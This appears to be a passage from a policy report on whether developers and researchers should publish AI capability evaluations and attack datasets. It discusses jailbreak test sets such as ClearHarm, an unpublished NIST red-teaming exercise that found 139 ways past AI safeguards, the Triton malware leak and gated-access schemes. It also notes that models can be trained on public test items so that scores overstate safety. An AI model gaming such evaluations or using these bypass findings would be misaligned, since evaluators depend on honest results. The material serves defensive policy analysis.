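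- **Threat relevance:** which dangerous ability the test measures, and what score would raise or remove concern
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there were, who wrote them and how the answers were marked
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the company tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get good answers
- **Performance:** the scores, with their margins of error
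- **Baseline:** how people, or other suitable comparisons, did on the same test
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, and how the result affected its decisions

Almost all the information STREAM calls for describes the measurement rather than the chemistry, so a company can publish most of it safely. The main exception is the sample question and answer, for which a company can choose a harmless example. If another detail would be hazardous, the company can leave it out but should say so. STREAM therefore treats redaction much as California does. Because it is a reporting standard, a company could run a badly designed test and still meet it in full, but readers would be able to see that the test was bad.

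### Reading one chemical section

Meta's report on its programming model CWM gives the model a score of 64.6% on the chemistry part of the WMDP benchmark. Readers can check this score relatively easily, because the benchmark's questions are public and anyone can download the model. Meta did not have to publish the report, because it trained CWM with less computing power than the thresholds in the state laws or the EU's presumption.

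| Subject in STREAM | What a reader can verify | What a reader cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What all 408 questions cover | Whether they track more dangerous chemistry |
| Construction and grading | The answer key, since a computer does the marking | Little of importance |
| Elicitation | Whether other ways of asking raise the score | What the model could do after extra training on dangerous chemistry, without doing that training |
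| Performance | The scores and margins of error, by running the test again | Little of importance |
| Baseline | The scores of the other three models, in the same way | How much a novice with a search engine would gain from the model |
| Interpretation | That CWM scored no higher than comparable models | Whether all of these models already know too much |

The first row is the weakest because WMDP checked its public questions against more sensitive ones only in biology. For chemistry, readers have to assume that a model that does badly on the public questions would also do badly on more sensitive ones.

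The score may also overstate how much chemistry CWM knows. If the wording of the choices reveals as many answers in chemistry as the *Deep Ignorance* study found in biology (32%), a model that knew no chemistry could score about 49%. CWM would then be only 16 points above such a model, not 40. Any reader can test this by giving the model the choices without the questions.

The last row matters most for safety. Meta's conclusion only compares the four models, so it would hold even if all of them were dangerous. It would have been more useful to test whether the models exceeded a fixed risk threshold set beforehand.

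For a closed model, much of the middle column belongs in the right column. A reader can put the same public questions to the released version of Claude or ChatGPT, but its safeguards may block some of them. The developer can switch the safeguards off and see what the model can answer without them, while everyone else depends on what the developer reports. The details of elicitation, including which safeguards were on, are therefore the most important to keep in a public summary of a closed model's results.

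## Do withheld attack datasets hold back defence?

When a developer leaves its test prompts out of a public report, it also keeps them from researchers who could use them to build better safeguards. An attack dataset is a collection of prompts, model outputs, traffic recordings or attack traces that people use to test or train defences. Many security researchers believe that withholding such datasets does more harm than good. Their case has four steps:

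1. Defences work only if their designers can train and test them on realistic attacks.
2. Nobody can check results that depend on private data.
3. Capable attackers will find or make the same material anyway.
4. Withholding it therefore hurts defenders more than attackers.

The case for withholding has the same form:

1. Some attack data gives real help to people who could not have produced it themselves.
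2. Defenders can do most of their work with safer substitutes.
3. Nobody can recall a dataset after release, and plants may take years to fix the weaknesses it reveals.
4. Release therefore costs the public more than withholding costs defenders.

The two conclusions conflict only when they concern the same dataset. The facts behind them differ considerably between malware, recordings of industrial equipment, lists of molecules and chatbot prompts.

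### Why industrial attack data is scarce

Intrusion detectors watch a plant's network traffic or sensor readings and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed such a detector. Only a third of the papers tested their detector on any public dataset, and the average paper used 1.3 datasets. One popular dataset comes from a miniature gas pipeline in a laboratory, and another from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Between them, they appeared in 20.4% of the papers, about three fifths of those that used public data.

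Few researchers compared the two. The pipeline data appeared in 11.8% of the papers and SWaT in 9.0%, so only two or three of the 609 can have used both. This matters because the datasets test different abilities. The pipeline data includes several runs of each attack but no separate period of normal operation, which some detectors need for training. SWaT covers seven normal days and then four days with 36 attacks, but none of the attacks is repeated, so it can't show how reliably a detector catches one particular kind of attack.

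Publishing data does not guarantee that others can check the results. According to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), almost no paper that used the SWaT dataset stated which version it had used.

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis et al., 2026) examines 83 datasets that earlier reviews had covered. Of these, 85.5% include attacks that disrupt an industrial process, but only seven (8.4%) follow an attack through several stages, for example from the office network into the controls. This gap is a problem because AI models have recently become much better at getting through office networks. About half of the 83 record things like household devices or ordinary computer networks rather than an industrial system.

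Only 13 of the datasets (15.7%) come purely from working systems rather than laboratories or simulations. The review classifies nine of the 13 as recordings of internet-connected devices outside industry. The other four come from energy and building systems and contain no attacks that the review could classify. So none of the 13 records an attack on a working industrial plant, the kind of data that a designer of plant defences would most like to have.

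#### Who is withholding it?

Attack datasets are scarce mainly for reasons other than researchers' fear of misuse. Lamberts and colleagues found that most teams made a dataset for one paper and never published it, and that plant operators rarely supply data. Few plants keep records that would capture an attack. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) calls the lack of attack data a major bottleneck, but attributes it to the rarity of attacks on real systems.

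Operators have some security reasons for keeping their data secret. Kampourakis and colleagues point out that recordings from a working plant may expose its process settings, production schedules and safety systems. Some of this information is also commercially secret, and an operator has little to gain from sharing any of it.

A rule that made researchers release everything would therefore bring out more laboratory data, which is the kind that already exists. This would still have some value. Use of public data grew after good public datasets appeared, and by 2021 they made up 54.7% of the datasets researchers used. But release alone does not make a dataset useful. Of the 35 public datasets that Lamberts and colleagues identified, 16 appeared in only one paper.

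#### Would more attacks make better detectors?

*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) provides the best test of whether withholding attack datasets holds back defence. Designers had reported detection rates above 99% for machine-learning detectors, but they had usually trained and tested them on the same types of attack. When Kus and colleagues left some types out of the training data, the detection rate for some of those types fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

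Supporters of release can argue that a detector which recognises only attacks it has seen should be trained on as many as possible. This approach is limited because attackers can invent attacks that are in nobody's dataset. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks of familiar types and 10% of the rest. It will catch 90% of all attacks only if about 90% of them are of familiar types. An attacker who has read the training data can avoid those types, so publishing it may make the detector less effective against the people it matters most to stop.

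Designers can also train a detector on normal behaviour alone and have it flag anything unusual, so that they need attack data only for testing. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that normal behaviour in a plant is repetitive and easier to collect than a variety of attacks. However, Kus and colleagues report that such detectors generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest inserting artificial attacks into recordings of normal operation. Synthetic networks serve a similar purpose for power grids.

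Researchers could fix some of the field's problems with the datasets they already have. For example, many split a recording at random into training and test parts, so nearly identical moments end up in both and the scores come out too high. Kampourakis and colleagues also found that none of the 18 studies they reviewed reported tests on a continuous stream of data, which is how a plant would use a detector. That is harder to fix, because few datasets suit such tests and researchers have no common way of running them.

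The claim that defences need realistic attacks is true for testing and partly true for training. The case for blaming cautious researchers is much weaker, because most of the missing industrial data was never theirs to release.

### What defenders learned from Triton

Industrial malware gives a rare chance to see what happens when withheld attack material gets out. In 2017 attackers installed malware known as Triton or Trisis on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These shut the plant down in an emergency, so someone who controls them could let an accident happen. Bugs in the malware triggered a shutdown that August, and investigators found the intruders. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

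The security company FireEye investigated the attack and chose not to share the malware's two main parts, but it published a detection rule, a description that security software can use to recognise the files. Dragos had also obtained samples and withheld the part that was not yet public.

The Trisis malware stayed secret for only a few months. Someone had already put one part on VirusTotal, a public malware repository, in August. CyberScoop's *Trisis has mistakenly been released on the open internet* reports that an employee of Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, uploaded the other part on 22 December. Schneider said it had wanted security companies to analyse the file. It had the file removed within 24 hours, but others had already copied and reposted it.

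People familiar with the investigation told CyberScoop that the leak had "lowered the barrier" for advanced hacking groups. They added that an ordinary hacker could not easily use the malware, because a real attack would take a lot of further work. Released attack material can therefore help some attackers without helping most of them.

Defenders built detection tools over the following months. Researchers at the security company Nozomi Networks and the independent specialist Marina Krotofil recreated the attack in a laboratory, and in August 2018 they released the second of two free tools. One tool recognises the malware's network traffic, and the other imitates a safety controller so that a plant can lure and detect intruders. Schneider wrote its own detection program and ran it for customers for months without finding another infection, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Release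 Free TRITON/TRISIS Malware Detection Tools*.

It is less clear that defenders needed the public leak. Schneider had the malware before it uploaded anything, and FireEye had written its rule from a private copy. Nozomi's team relied partly on material that was for sale or free online. Nozomi's co-founder, Andrea Carcano, said the attack was easier to recreate than everyone believed, but Schneider replied that it still took considerable skill. If Carcano is right, attackers could have written their own code, so withholding it protected plants less than FireEye and Dragos hoped, whereas Schneider's view implies that the leaked code was more useful to attackers, because most of them lacked the skill to write it.

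Plants were slow to install the fix. Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but in March 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack, and that the group behind Triton was still active against energy companies. Detection tools were available within a year, but some plants remained exposed for at least four years. No publicly known attack has reused the leaked code, though few plants could detect such an attack.

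Schneider was trying to share the file with defenders, and its mistake was to use a channel that anyone could read. A private exchange among security companies would have given defenders most of the benefit. The Triton case therefore supports giving other defenders access to attack material, but it is poor evidence for giving everyone access.

### A list of toxic molecules

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, published by Fabio Urbina and colleagues in 2022, describes how the best-known withheld dataset in chemistry was made. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how new technology might help people make chemical weapons. To prepare, the company's researchers tested whether their drug-design model could propose poisons. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it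 predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others appeared to be new.

Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules. They published how many there were, how long the experiment took and a general account of it, but withheld the list. Governments and other researchers could do a lot with the published information. The paper became a standard example in discussions of AI and weapons, and it gave developers of similar models a reason to think about who should have access to them. The researchers suggested letting people use such models through a controlled online service, with code and data available on request.

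Nobody outside the team could find out how serious the result was. The model's toxicity predictions may be wrong, and some of the 40,000 molecules it listed may be impossible to make. If the model was right about 1% of them and a chemist could make a tenth of those, the list contained 40 usable poisons. If both figures were 50%, it contained 10,000. The published number is consistent with either, so describing the list as 40,000 chemical weapons goes well beyond the evidence. A trusted laboratory could have checked a random sample on paper and published the two percentages without naming a molecule.

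A chemical supplier could have checked orders against the full list, but an attacker could also have read it and chosen a chemical that wasn't on it. A supplier would do better to run a toxicity model on each suspicious order, which doesn't require the list.

Urbina and colleagues admitted that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. This supports the claim that capable attackers will get such material anyway. But if a skilled attacker can rebuild a dataset in an afternoon, so can a skilled defender, and withholding it delays the defender by only an afternoon. Release would mainly benefit people who can't rebuild the dataset, and the claim about capable attackers doesn't cover them. These people are defenders at small companies and public agencies with few chemists, and attackers who have the means to use a poison but not to find one.

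### ClearHarm: questions without answers

In June 2025 the non-profit FAR.AI released a dataset of dangerous questions for testing chatbots. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) explain in *ClearHarm* that many questions in older datasets were ambiguous, so a model could reasonably answer them or a tester could make them innocent by changing a word. A public chatbot should always refuse ClearHarm's 179 prompts, which are requests for help with biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons.

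This made it a better test. In FAR.AI's own trials, many jailbreaks that had looked very effective on older datasets were much less useful for getting answers to these questions. Someone relying on the older datasets could have spent months defending against the wrong techniques. This is good evidence that researchers need realistic attacks to test on.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the set as large enough for evaluation but not for training. It is fairly small even for evaluation. If a chatbot refused all 179 questions, its true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 1.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the five subjects have about 36 questions each, a perfect score in one subject would rule out only failure rates above about 8%. A company with millions of users would want a test with many more questions before calling its safeguards reliable.

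The team judged ClearHarm's content correctly, because it contains questions and no answers, and an attacker seldom learns anything from a question. The size limit adds little protection, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions in a single conversation and anyone could ask a model for more. A file that paired each question with a working jailbreak and a correct answer would be far more dangerous at any size.

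Publishing a test can also make its results less reliable, even if the questions are harmless. A developer can train its model to refuse the 179 published questions, deliberately or by accident, without making it refuse others like them. A later perfect score would then be weak evidence that the model refuses similar questions. Testers who want to measure progress over several years need a second, private set of questions. Keeping that set secret makes the evidence more reliable, provided that somebody independent of the developer holds it.

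### When security is not the reason

Organisations also withhold results for reasons unrelated to misuse. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI. The participants found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. The organisers wrote a report, but NIST never published it.

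WIRED revealed this in August 2025. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that NIST had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected that the reason was the new administration's hostility to work on diversity. Another participant recalls in a short note, *unofficial publication* (2025), that it was January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

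These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, and NIST and its parent department declined to comment. But security is a poor explanation for withholding the whole report. NIST could have removed the working techniques and published the number of successes, the kinds of failure and the lessons for its guidance. Participants found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use, and publishing that finding would not have helped an attacker. In July 2025 the administration's own AI plan called for more of this kind of testing.

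In November 2025, NIST showed that it can publish such work by releasing a pilot study from the same testing programme (NIST, 2025). Its testers tried, for instance, to make chatbots reveal the plots of television programmes, which served as a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. Because the tasks were harmless, NIST could print its test questions and the testers' instructions in full. It remains uncertain how well a chatbot's handling of television plots predicts its handling of sensitive information about chemical plants.

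Less dramatic motives for withholding data are probably more common. A team with the only copy of a dataset can get several papers out of it before its rivals can start. Preparing data for other people takes weeks and earns little credit. A company may not want customers to see how often its product fails. When an organisation says its data is too dangerous to publish, a simple test is whether that would still be true of a version without the technical details. If it would not, and the organisation still publishes nothing, it probably has another reason.

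### What security conferences require

Academic conferences can counter these motives because researchers need to publish in them. Since its 2025 edition, USENIX Security, one of the largest conferences in the field, has expected authors to share their data and code by default. Authors who withhold something must justify it in an appendix. As with California's rule on redactions in safety reports, readers at least learn what is missing and why.

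The Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsors many conferences, awards one badge to authors who place their material in a public archive and another to authors whose material reviewers confirm is complete and works. Authors can earn the second without making anything public. A few reviewers can therefore check private data, so the claim that nobody can is too strong.

The check has limits. The reviewers are volunteers, often doctoral students, with a few weeks to do the work. They can confirm that a program produces the numbers in a paper, but they seldom have the time or expertise to judge whether the recorded attacks are realistic. They also check the material only once, whereas researchers keep finding errors in public datasets for years. If the material contains controlled technical information, showing it to a foreign reviewer may be a deemed export.

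For the most sensitive infrastructure data, a conference could appoint one or two reviewers with the necessary permissions to work at the data holder's site. The reviewers could then publish a short statement of what they checked. This would also answer part of Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that outsiders have to take claims about Anthropic's nuclear classifier on trust.

### Gated access

Dataset holders can take a middle course between full release and complete secrecy by giving access only to vetted people. The vetting can be very light. The Singapore centre that runs SWaT gives its data to researchers who fill in a request form, and the dataset is still one of the most widely used in the field. Holders of more dangerous material can choose between three main arrangements.

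| Arrangement | How it works | What a researcher can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted download | The holder checks applicants and sends them a copy | Train, test and inspect every record | Any copy can leak |
| Secure environment | Researchers send their code to the data, and staff check what comes out | Train and test, with limited inspection | High cost and slow approval |
| Testing service | The holder runs a submitted defence on the data and returns a score | Test only | The researcher can't see why the defence failed |

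#### Tiers by risk

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five levels, with tighter controls on data that would do more to help an AI model learn dangerous skills. The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that would make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous to people. The controls would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public, and officials would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

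Some evidence suggests that withholding data in this way works. When developers trained two biological models without certain viral data, the models were noticeably worse at related tasks. But training one of them further on some of the missing data restored part of the ability. Leaving data out of a model therefore protects little if anyone can download the data and train the model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most dangerous data could make it safer to release the models openly, which would benefit researchers who can't afford to build their own.

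They also admit that their levels are preliminary. They assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence, to learn the most dangerous skills. If future models can learn those skills from sequences alone, the levels will be wrong.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) applies a similar idea to the models, with access ranging from free download, to release only to vetted researchers, to a closed online service. Such controls matter more for biological models than for chatbots, because a biological model can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

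Nobody has drawn up an agreed set of levels for infrastructure. An adapted version might look like this:

| Level | Example | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation of a laboratory plant; harmless test questions | Open |
| 1 | Attacks on a laboratory plant with invented settings | Request form |
| 2 | Prompts that still defeat a current model's safeguards | The developer and vetted testers |
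| 3 | Industrial malware; recordings of attacks on real sites | Secure environment or testing service |
| 4 | A checked, working plan against a named site | The site's operator and the authorities |

The levels would have to change over time. A prompt could move from level 2 to level 0 once every affected developer had blocked it, unless it also worked on an open-weight model. A recording from a real site might have to stay at level 3 until the operator replaced the equipment.

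#### Secure environments

Health researchers already use secure environments such as OpenSAFELY in England, which lets approved researchers run programs on patients' records without taking any away, and keeps a public log of every job. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as evidence that the approach works at scale, though not yet for training large AI models. They would also forbid researchers to take away a model trained on the most dangerous data, because it might reproduce that data. Under that rule, a university team could train a detector on recordings of real attacks but might not be allowed to install it in a plant, which would defeat the purpose of training it. For infrastructure, a better rule would be to release the detector once staff had checked that nobody could extract the recordings from it.

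Charnock and colleagues examine the same trade-off for outsiders who test AI models. They distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send questions and read answers. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings, and at the highest, they can see everything and retrain the model. Testers with deeper access are more likely to find a hidden danger, but they can also learn how the safeguards work and where they fail, and that information would help an attacker if it leaked.

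They think developers can manage most of this risk with measures familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware, can in principle let two parties run a test without showing each other their secrets, but Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.

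Governments currently get the deepest access, and few university laboratories could expect the same. To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its models without safeguards, unreleased safeguard prototypes, and its internal policy guidance between May and August 2025, CyberScoop reported.

#### Services that return only scores

A testing service suits infrastructure well because defenders often need test results more than they need the data. A company that sells intrusion detectors could submit its product, and the dataset holder could report that it caught 70 of 100 withheld attacks. Without sharing any recordings, the holder could also say which broad stage of an attack the product missed.

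Scores can leak data if the holder is careless. If a test has 1,000 items and the service reports the exact number correct, a dishonest company could submit a program that reads the hidden data and chooses its answers so that the score encodes some of it. Each score has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits of information. Extracting a secret setting of 20 characters, or 160 bits, would take about 17 submissions. Rounding scores to the nearest 5% would raise that to about 37, and a limit of three submissions a year would make the attack hardly worth trying. These measures would also stop honest companies from adjusting their products until they happened to pass.

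The service does not help researchers who need to train a defence or understand why it failed. They would still need a secure environment or safer data of the same kind.

### Who is left out

Vetting keeps out many defenders as well as some attackers. Nationality is the most obvious barrier. A US holder that gives technical data to a foreign researcher may need an export licence, and many holders will find it easier to accept only Americans. The US Department of Homeland Security's former IMPACT programme shared security datasets only with researchers in the United States and a few approved countries. CyberScoop reported that the plant hit in the Triton attack was in Saudi Arabia, so a similar rule could have excluded engineers in the country where the attack happened.

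The cost of access also excludes some people. A secure environment may require special hardware, lawyers to negotiate the agreement and staff to keep the records. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the hardware for protected computing is not widely available to academic researchers. A large security company can recover these costs from its customers, but a small waterworks or a university in a poor country can't afford them, even though its equipment may be older and more exposed.

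Holders also tend to trust institutions more than individuals. They may ask for a university address, a security clearance or a reference from someone they know. Independent researchers have found many serious flaws in industrial equipment, and some have none of these. A holder that is itself the subject of the research also has a reason to favour friendly testers and turn away critics.

If rules on nationality, money and affiliation each let in 60% of qualified researchers, and the three are independent, only 22% meet all three. The other 78% are not necessarily riskier. In practice the barriers overlap and exclude the same groups, since a researcher in a poor country is likely to face all three.

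A testing service could reduce the unfairness, because a score without technical detail is much easier to share across borders than a recording of an attack. Public funding for secure environments, which Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biology, would help with the cost. To limit favouritism, a holder could let an independent panel decide on applications and hear appeals. The holder could also publish how many applications it refused each year, with the applicants' countries and types of employer. Those figures would contain no attack data, and they would show whether the process was stopping attackers or mostly excluding people the holder didn't know.
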